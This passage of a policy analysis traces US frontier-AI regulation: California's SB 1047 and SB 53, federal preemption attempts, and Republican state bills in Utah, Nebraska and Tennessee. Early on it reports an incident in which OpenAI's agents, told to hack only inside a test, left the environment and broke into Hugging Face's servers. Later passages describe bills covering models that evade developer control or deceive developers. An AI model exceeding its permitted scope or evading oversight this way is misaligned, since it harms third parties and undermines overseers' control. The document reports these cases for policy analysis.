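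At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text partly supports him. It counted a model's autonomous behaviour "other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if the behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it made no general exception for evaluations. OpenAI had asked the models to hack but not to leave the test environment. But the company could have argued that breaking into one firm's servers did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

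The case for audits is clearer. Under SB 1047, audits would have started in January 2026, about half a year before the attack. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate afterwards, but Mission Local reports that it confined them to an 18-day period. They also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A mandatory auditor would have had less reason to accept such terms. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the organisations' report was good but contained little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

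Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who fought SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

### Carnegie's study of the law in practice

Carnegie returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), which advises California on carrying out SB 53 and identifies three weaknesses: the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, it has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and the law is not ready for AI that fully automates AI research. According to the paper, dangers that legislators called hypothetical in 2024, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, are serious and documented.

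Much still depends on how officials decide which companies the law covers, how much detail a safety framework needs, and which incident reports to prioritize. A vague framework could satisfy the duty to publish while revealing little. The study nevertheless calls the law "a critical first step" and treats it as a source of evidence for federal policy.

The study's authors are well informed but not independent of the law. Cuéllar, Scott Singer and Ian Klaus of Carnegie had worked on the 2025 expert report, whose approach the study assesses. By publication, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, one of the few companies that SB 53 covers. Two other authors had moved to the funder Coefficient Giving, and one to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, advised on the study and had since joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the findings wrong,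 and the study does criticize the law on reporting, where companies would prefer to do less. But the companies, the funders and the regulator all draw their staff from the same small group of people who understand these laws.

Newsom has gone further than the study. In September 2026 he signed two laws on auditing. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that one creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved assessors and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor, but recommendations his administration published on 18 November would. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could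 also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

Some of the new proposals go well beyond SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down but left the state to seek a court order. They are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will have to decide whether to sign them.

### What SB 53 owes to the report, the veto and the industry

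Most of what is in SB 53 predates the expert report. Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the 10^26 threshold were all in SB 1047 before Newsom convened the group. Companies had also promised, at an international summit in 2024, to publish safety frameworks. If shared content were the only evidence, SB 1047 would be a more likely source for SB 53 than the report.

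The case for the report's influence is stronger, because Wiener added the main duties within weeks of its publication, and he and his staff said that he was following it. The report also made it easier for Newsom to sign. He had asked for a law based on evidence, and experts he had chosen, including one who had opposed the earlier bill, now recommended disclosure. Carnegie's influence came mainly from helping a governor who had rejected one safety bill to accept another, which a think tank that had campaigned for SB 1047 could hardly have done.

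The veto did more to determine the law's scope. Wiener did not try again with a shutdown requirement or a ban on dangerous releases, and he told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". Bargaining then determined how strong the remaining duties were. The best evidence is the audits, which the experts wanted and the July draft included, but which were gone by September. Wherever the report's recommendations went further than the companies and the governor's office would accept, they seem to have failed. Because the edits were made in secret, it is impossible to say how much of this was the companies' doing and how much was Newsom's.

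California may have been able to pass a stronger law in September 2025. Less than a year later, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits, with hardly any opposition in its legislature. But the Illinois bill had two advantages that Wiener's lacked: few frontier developers are based in the state, and OpenAI was itself asking Congress to require audits by the time Pritzker signed the bill.

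## The campaign to override state AI laws

One section of the 2025 budget bill would have suspended state regulation of AI for ten years, preventing California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier AI laws until July 2035. The idea came from a free-market think tank, and it divided conservatives so badly that the Senate removed the section by 99 votes to 1. The White House and its allies have looked for other ways to override state laws ever since.

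### Thierer's learning period

In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium", a temporary ban on certain new AI rules while the technology developed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes his view that it should block "any new general-purpose AI regulator". He modeled the proposal on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. That act banned governments from taxing internet service for three years. An article in The Washington Times (2024) recommended the same model for AI and noted that Congress later made the tax ban permanent, a precedent that could also support doubts that a pause on AI laws would be temporary.

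Thierer took the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). He said that Congress would ideally override state and local barriers outright, but he doubted that members could agree on a national framework and thought it legally difficult to decide exactly which state laws to displace. He argued that a moratorium would postpone both problems and give small companies and open-source developers "breathing space" while existing laws dealt with harm. He thought the matter was urgent because legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

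The committee published its own moratorium on a Sunday night in May. Thierer told a reporter that he had written none of the text, though he praised it as "an ambitious approach". He had proposed pausing certain new rules at every level of government, including the federal one. The committee's text instead left federal agencies free to regulate, and it suspended state laws already in force.

R Street's role in the moratorium idea is well documented. Thierer had promoted a moratorium for a year and urged it on the committee a few weeks before the committee adopted one, and news reports trace the idea to him. But R Street seems to have supplied a method to people who already wanted to override state laws, and the committee might have acted against those laws without him. His submission quotes the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, warning against regulating like "Europe or California", and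 a venture capital firm complaining that state rules would "cripple Little Tech".

### How the moratorium would have worked

Section 43201 of the House bill would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. Legislatures could still have passed such laws during that period.

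States would have kept their general powers under the moratorium. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer stressed that they could still pass technology-neutral rules. A state could have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have made frontier developers publish safety frameworks, because that duty applies only to AI. General laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

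Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's rules require each part of a budget bill to affect federal spending or revenue. The House had attached the moratorium to money for new computer systems at the Commerce Department. Senate Republicans instead made it a condition of federal funding for broadband, so that a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. The Brennan Center, a progressive legal institute, warned that the Senate's wording might still bind every state.

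### Conservatives against the moratorium

*Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025) appeared on the Fox News website on 6 June, the day after the Senate version came out. Daniel Cochrane, who worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, argued that states had been the first line of defence against large technology companies while Congress did nothing. His examples, mostly from Republican states, included a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices and a Utah law that makes companies tell customers when they are dealing with an AI.

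Cochrane's best point was that the phrase "automated decision systems" could cover the software that chooses what people see on TikTok or Instagram. At least 12 states had laws requiring parental consent or age checks for children on social media, and a company could have argued that the moratorium suspended them. The bill, which its supporters described as protecting AI start-ups, might therefore have undone a decade of conservative work on child safety.

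Cochrane did, however, propose "narrow, targeted limits" to stop states from imposing "doomer AI standards" on the rest of the country, and named California and Colorado as the models to block. The label did not fit well, since Colorado's law concerned discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and housing, and Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047. But the proposal shows where safety-focused groups stood with Heritage in 2025, because it would have protected state laws on the harms that social conservatives cared about and overridden the kind of law that became SB 53.

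The Institute for Family Studies has been more sympathetic to the states. It accepts that Congress may override state law but objects to doing so broadly. In *New IFS Report on State AI Laws* (2026), Hayden argues that technology lobbyists have sought the widest possible preemption. Hayden prefers a federal law that lets states add stronger protections for children and consumers.

Thierer's case deals with frontier AI more than either of these does. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025, he argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge the risks of frontier models. He also cited three Democratic governors who worried about conflicting state rules. One of them, Kathy Hochul of New York, had said that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". But when she signed the RAISE Act three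 months later, her answer was for states to copy one another, an option Thierer's argument does not account for.

The moratorium failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, turned against it. She had briefly accepted Senator Ted Cruz's five-year version, which exempted laws on child safety and musicians' likenesses, but decided the exemptions were too weak and moved to delete the whole provision. Opposition was weaker than the vote on 1 July suggests, because even Cruz voted for deletion once he had lost.

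In R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, Thierer blamed "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans, which he called "the differentiating factor." His account is credible because he had no reason to flatter the people who had beaten him. It also suggests that Heritage and the Institute for Family Studies were expressing a distrust that many Republican politicians already felt. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against the provision, and they probably influenced senators more than any think tank did.

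### The progressive case and the missing federal rule

*The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) reported that the first reaction of Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute to the moratorium was "This is absurd". More than 140 organisations, from universities to labour unions, signed an open letter arguing that the moratorium would let companies build harmful systems without consequences. The Brennan Center objected that the federal government could not refuse to act on AI and also forbid the states to act. A writer for Lawfare thought the provision probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

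The Washington Times article, by contrast, had argued that Congress could claim exclusive control of interstate commerce in AI and then choose not to regulate it. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, cites a Supreme Court ruling against this, under which Congress may not simply forbid states to pass laws on a subject but must create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. Making the moratorium a condition of funding might have avoided the problem, since Congress has more freedom to attach terms to its money.

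Some free-market writers saw the lack of a federal rule as an advantage. A piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) called the moratorium "a pragmatic compromise" and argued that state laws let members of Congress avoid hard decisions, so blocking those laws would increase the pressure to write a good federal one.

In Carnegie's history, by contrast, the threat of conflicting state rules led two industries to seek federal ones. Car makers opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes in the early 1960s, and asked for national standards only when New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Food companies lobbied for a federal law on nutrition labels once many states were considering bills. A moratorium would therefore have removed an important reason for companies to bargain.

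### When national rules beat state ones

Fu and Phillips-Robins start from the economic principle that a problem should be regulated by the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decisions. States do better when markets vary by place and local officials know them well. Varied rules also let governments learn from one another. National rules work better when companies gain from operating on a large scale, since each extra set of rules adds costs that the state imposing it can ignore. They also work better when a subject needs scarce expertise, as nuclear power does.

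The case for national rules applies to frontier model development because a developer spends heavily on research and computing before it has a product, and can then serve each extra customer cheaply with much the same model. A mortgage lender that uses AI, by contrast, works in a market that states already supervise. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore suggest that Congress begin with model development, especially national security risks and transparency, and leave most uses of AI to the states.

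Congress has usually overridden state laws on new technology for one of three reasons: conflicting rules were dividing a national industry, one state was imposing its preferences on everyone, or the subject needed federal expertise. The second reason has required more than an unusual state law. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food from 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a weaker national standard that replaced Vermont's rule. In that case, experts also broadly agreed that the food was safe, and about half the states were considering similar rules.

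Carnegie published this analysis before Newsom signed SB 53 and concluded that no general override was needed yet. The case for a federal rule on frontier models is stronger now that three states have laws and Illinois requires audits that the others do not. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time to act is after state laws start to conflict but before they become entrenched. Even then, their reasoning does not support a moratorium without federal rules, because Congress has typically replaced the state rules it removed. It also gives Thierer's side a reason for caution, since a single federal regulator can slow an industry more than several states would.

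### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws, and failed again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Institute for Family Studies complained that the text was secret, so voters could not know what negotiators were discussing.

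Trump then acted alone. In December he signed an order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes the public alarm that such efforts had caused since May, when the technology seemed to threaten jobs and Congress seemed unable to respond. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so Trump's order gave tasks to federal agencies, most of them due by 11 March. An article by Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) found that only one agency had met its deadline by late June:

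- The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, or the notice that would deny certain broadband money to states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard until Commerce produced its list.
- The Federal Trade Commission had not explained when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws.

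The task force's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, a court then blocked the law, and legislators moved to replace it with a narrower one. Jung doubts that lawsuits alone can override state AI laws, because each lawsuit deals with only one law and the government had relied on a private company to bring the Colorado case. The White House also pressured Republican legislators in Utah over their own frontier AI bill.

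### The coalition letter and the White House framework

On 28 January 2026, 43 organisations asked Congress to override "certain" state AI laws for a limited period. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group in Charles Koch's network, led the letter, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories included the free-market think tanks R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, as well as Americans for Tax Reform and technology trade associations. Eleven were state or regional think tanks, such as the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and the Mackinac Center in Michigan, which were asking Congress to limit their own states' legislatures.

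The coalition was less broad than its number of signatories might imply. Concerned Veterans for America and the LIBRE Initiative belong to the Koch network too, and neither Heritage nor the Institute for Family Studies signed. The letter shows how far the request had shrunk since the ten-year moratorium. It said existing laws would still apply and Congress would use the time to write a national framework. It also made a new argument about affordability, claiming that companies pass the cost of complying with many state laws on to consumers. The letter gave no figures for this and did not say which laws Congress should override or for how long.

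The White House sent Congress its own proposals on 20 March. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* (2026) lists the seven subjects they cover, beginning with child protection. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or punish fraud, along with control over where companies build data centres and how state agencies use AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development, or to punish developers when others use their models to break the law.

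This partly met Cochrane's objections. It exempted the subjects that had turned social conservatives against the moratorium and kept the ban on rules for developers. But the exemption for laws on children covered only "generally applicable" ones, so a state rule written specifically for AI companion chatbots might not qualify.

Like the moratorium, the framework would have overridden the states' frontier laws and put very little in their place to address catastrophic risk. It asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies could evaluate advanced models, but opposed a new federal body to make rules for AI.

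### How many state AI laws there are

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the framework by saying that 50 states were "going in fifty different directions" and that legislators had introduced 1,200 AI bills that year. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), published two days before the committee released the moratorium, made a similar claim. Most bills never become law, so the number introduced is a better measure of legislators' interest than of companies' obligations.

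The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and the Institute for Family Studies disagree about much else, but both have counted state AI laws. The Consumer Federation published its count in September 2025, in *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025). The Institute published its count later, soon after the White House framework. Each also cites a second tally.

| Count | Period | AI laws enacted | Laws that regulate AI companies |
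|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | 2023 to 2025 | 276 | 33, in 12 states |
| MultiState, cited by the institute | 2025 | 136 | 26 |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025, up to 11 August | 219 | Not counted |
| International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited by the federation | 2025, up to July | Not counted | 6 |

The institute's total is the largest mainly because it covers three years. It is consistent with other figures. Subtracting the 107 laws Carnegie cites for 2024 and MultiState's 136 for 2025 leaves 33 for 2023, when interest in AI was only beginning to grow.

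The federation stopped its 2025 count in August but still found 83 more laws than MultiState did late in the year. It used a Vanderbilt University database that includes almost any AI legislation, even laws that only set up a task force or provide funding, while MultiState probably used a narrower definition. The privacy association's figure is much smaller still because it counts only laws that apply to private organisations across all industries.

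Winters and Weiland also found that 136 of their 219 laws, or 62 per cent, came from states that Trump won in 2024. The 136 matches MultiState's total only by coincidence. They use the figure to rebut Thierer's warning that large Democratic states would set national policy. But the federation stopped counting in August, so it missed the two state laws that mattered most for frontier AI in 2025. California's governor signs most of the year's bills in September and October, and Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December.

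These counts differ, but they all contradict Sacks. Few of the laws put duties on AI companies, and the institute found that states had similar concerns, such as transparency, safety and accountability. Dean Ball, who was working for Trump when the moratorium failed, had said that only a few dozen of the 1,000 bills were substantive regulation.

Thierer also complains that one large state can set rules for the whole country, as California arguably has with SB 53. The counts do not bear on this complaint, but it undermines his first one, that state laws form a patchwork. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they have one standard to meet, and New York and Illinois have mostly copied it. The dispute over frontier AI is therefore mainly about who should write the rules and how strict they should be.

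### Federal bills before and after the elections

More politicians were willing to consider overriding state laws once Congress began drafting replacements. Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium because she objected to preemption without protections, released a draft in March 2026 that would override state laws that conflicted with it but let states protect children and consumers more strongly.

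In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at model development, but not laws on the use of AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gave an example of a law that would be overridden, a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Carnegie and Thierer had each suggested a similar line between developing and using AI the previous September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

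The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it. The institute wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any doubt in the states' favour. A group of House Democrats working on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for discussion.

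Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its uniform national standards for transparency, incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would also impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let the commerce secretary restrict a developer in an emergency. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Congress had made a similar bargain over nutrition labels, where states enforced standards they could not change.

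This was much closer to what safety-focused groups had been asking for, but they disliked giving up state laws in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override of state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a similar exchange, whereas a year earlier the states had been offered nothing in return for an override. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators' draft would have overridden state laws while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models.

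Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and the version now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats also plan bills on legal liability and the cost of electricity for data centres. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

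Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto could force Democrats to accept a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. But a stalemate would suit the states better than it would suit Cato, because state laws would stay in place and other legislatures could copy them while Congress argued. Companies that want a single national standard therefore have more reason to make concessions to get one than they did in 2025.

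Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that instead of passing a separate AI bill, Democrats could add AI rules to legislation that Congress has to pass every year, as Scalise tried to do with the ban on state laws.

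## Republican state bills in Utah and Montana

After Congress twice declined to block state AI laws, the White House began pressing Republican states not to pass them. It started with Utah, where a Republican legislator had introduced a frontier AI bill in January 2026 that mostly followed California's SB 53. Montana, by contrast, had passed a law in April 2025 that makes it harder for the state to regulate computing of any kind.

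### What HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a first-term representative, sponsored Utah's HB 286. The state's earlier AI laws had required little of companies. ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* describes how Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let companies test AI systems under negotiated terms. The state mostly required companies to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI. HB 286 would have given the office the harder job of collecting reports on the most capable models in the world.

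The amended text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) uses California's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. A company above both would have had to write, publish and follow a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risk. The bill defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The Republican bill also covered loss of control, which it described as a model "evading control of the frontier developer or user".

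The bill's other half concerned children and has no counterpart in SB 53. A company above the thresholds would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. A chatbot's behaviour would have counted as harming a child if the same behaviour by a person would legally amount to intentionally or recklessly causing the child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

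Large developers would also have had to:

- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model;
- report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk;
- send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally;
- run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns.

Fines went up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

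The bill was stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and the whistleblower protections covered employees generally, not only those responsible for safety. The bill might also have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened two months after the bill's planned start date of 6 May. Developers would have had to report a loss of control that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the exception for safety evaluations applied only to incidents in which a model had deceived its developer. OpenAI could still have argued that the risk had not increased materially. The bill did not require independent audits, though companies would have had to describe how they used outside assessors.

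### The unanimous vote and the one-sentence memo

A House committee recommended the bill on 27 January by eight votes to none, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

The White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs responded on 12 February with a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It declares "categorical" opposition to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gives no further reason. Axios' *Scoop* reported that officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks but, according to a source, had not suggested any changes that would make the bill acceptable.

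Supporters of the bill felt betrayed because Trump's December order on state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. But the law firm Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* points out that the order did not exempt every state law that gives child safety as a reason, which left the administration free to object to the rest of a bill like Fiefia's.

When the bill reached the House floor, Fiefia told members about a teenager who had died by suicide after using a chatbot, and accused the chatbot's maker of skipping its own safety procedures to beat a competitor. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without defeating it. The House never took a final vote. On 6 March, the last day of the session, clerks filed the bill with others that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

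The memo was probably the main reason the bill failed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* quotes Melissa McKay, a child safety campaigner in Utah, as saying the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. She supported the bill and had reason to blame its opponents, but her account is consistent with remarks from the other side by the House speaker, Mike Schultz. He said, as quoted by PYMNTS, that he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states writing national security matters into their laws. The bill might have struggled even without the memo, since KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* notes that a separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House 68 to 1 and then fell short in the Senate.

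Fifty Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the pressure on Utah and other states. But legislative leaders decide which bills come to a vote, so the White House had to persuade only a few people. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called these leadership positions "choke points" and asked whether the people holding them would "get intimidated".

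### Conservative support for the bill

The Institute for Family Studies backed HB 286 soon after the memo. In its *Utah Poll* (2026), Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey accused the White House of breaking its promise to leave child safety laws alone and told Utah lawmakers that voters would support them if they passed the bill.

The institute had been polling voters on federal preemption since June 2025, and had opposed broad preemption on behalf of families, before it received a grant in 2026 from a fund that mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. The grant therefore may not explain its interest in a frontier AI bill.

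An opinion article in Deseret News that cites the institute's polling shows that some social conservatives had come to worry about superintelligence as well as harm to children. Like most conservative arguments for AI laws, it begins with children whom chatbots had encouraged to kill themselves. It then quotes David Sacks, the architect of the White House's AI policy, as acknowledging a "nonzero risk" of an AI that people could not control. The article argues that developers are openly trying to build superintelligence and that Utah has every right to prepare for it, an argument that hawkish think tanks had seldom made.

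Free-market groups were divided. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute defended the bill in the Washington Examiner (*Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, 2026). He distrusted European and Californian rules as much as Adam Thierer did, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that multinational companies tend to follow the strictest rules they face, so if American states did nothing, Europe and China would set the terms. He also pointed out that large technology companies already benefit from limited liability and other legal protections, so they hardly operate in a free market. A tracker from Writing Partners (2026) lists the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, as an opponent of the bill.

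### Encode, the Secure AI Project and the charge of left-wing money

Two advocacy groups ran most of the campaign for HB 286: Encode, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* describes what they did. On 14 January, shortly before Fiefia introduced the bill, Encode gave $10,000 to his state Senate campaign. The Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House, and a local official as lobbyists, and its co-founder and one of its analysts also registered to lobby. The two groups commissioned a poll, and Encode paid for mass text messages that used the results to attack "an unelected White House bureaucrat".

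The Examiner alleged that left-wing funding had caused a fight among Republicans in a conservative state. It pointed to Encode's support from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and to 2024 grants of $125,000 from an organisation linked to Omidyar and $100,000 from a foundation run by Democratic donors. Several of Encode's staff had worked for Democratic politicians. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, but its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy.

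Adam Billen of Encode replied that Encode was nonpartisan and had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on a law against sexual deepfakes. He said that in Utah it had worked with policymakers and bereaved parents "on both sides of the aisle". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said his group supported legislators of both parties and that HB 286 was popular with voters in both parties.

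The Examiner was right about the groups' connections, but it left out a large donor. Tallinn's 2025 grant to Encode was more than twice the two 2024 grants combined, and he also funded the Secure AI Project. His giving fits the description "AI safety donor" much better than "left-wing donor". To show why conservatives should be wary, the newspaper quoted a researcher's 2021 warning about liberal money in conservative organisations. The warning predates the bill by five years and does not quite apply, since neither Encode nor the Secure AI Project calls itself conservative.

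The texts of the bills are better evidence of the groups' influence than the groups' donors are. The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026) appeared on 15 January, within days of Utah's bill. Both groups had lobbyists in both states. Much of the language the two bills share is also in California's law, so either sponsor could have copied it from there. But both bills also define a child safety incident, in almost the same words, by how the law would judge a person who behaved like the chatbot. Since the bills came out so close together, they probably had a common draft. Billen said Encode had helped to "craft smart policy" in Utah, and Fiefia's press release, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credited "extensive input" from AI experts and child safety groups.

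The two groups very likely helped write the bill, but it does not follow that their money steered Utah, which in the end did not do what they wanted. One of the Secure AI Project's lobbyists had registered there in October 2025, three months before Encode's $10,000 donation, so the money looks more like help for a legislator who was already interested than payment for his interest. Encode was still unwise to donate days before he introduced the bill, because the timing made an ordinary campaign contribution look like a purchase.

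### Nebraska and Tennessee

The two groups ran similar campaigns in Nebraska and Tennessee. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) cites records showing that they hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state by mid-March. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that much of the interest came from politicians who had approached the group.

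Senator Tanya Storer's Nebraska bill, LB 1083, placed similar duties on frontier developers but applied its child safety rules to more companies, covering any firm with $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users. At the hearing on 9 February, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project argued that legislators lack the expertise to write technical rules, so developers should write their own standards, publish them and be held accountable for breaking them, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. The state attorney general's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference also spoke for the bill. Nobody testified against it, but in March the technology trade association CCIA (2026) wrote to Storer to oppose it.

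The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its whole text with rules on human-like chatbots, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The new version dropped the rules on catastrophic risk but was tougher on chatbot companies than the original. It would have required them to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, barred minors from human-like features and let parents sue. The legislature shelved it on 17 April, and passed a milder chatbot law by 49 votes to 0 as part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026).

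Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials had spoken to legislators in both Nebraska and Tennessee. The timing of the change in Nebraska is consistent with White House influence, but no one involved has confirmed it. In Tennessee, Senate sponsor Ken Yager told a committee on 7 April that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. He said the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots."

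Two weeks earlier, Yager had presented the full bill to another committee as a child-protection measure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Accounts differ on how much the White House removed. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a bill that still required plans for catastrophic risks, and quotes Doris citing the White House's review in the bill's favour.

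Despite the concessions, the Tennessee bill died when the session ended. The House had passed its version 94 to 0 on 16 April (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026), but the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, had argued that even rules for chatbots alone could make Tennessee a target for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws. The only chatbot bill to pass in Tennessee that session bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals, according to the *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state commission.

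These bills got a hearing because they combined child safety with catastrophic risk. The combination brought in family and church groups that had never worked on frontier AI, and it gave sponsors a reason to act that voters could easily understand. But the White House could easily separate the two parts, accepting the provisions on children, which its own order had exempted, and asking sponsors to delete those on frontier models. A sponsor who had presented the bill as child protection then had little reason to refuse.

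### What the polls measured

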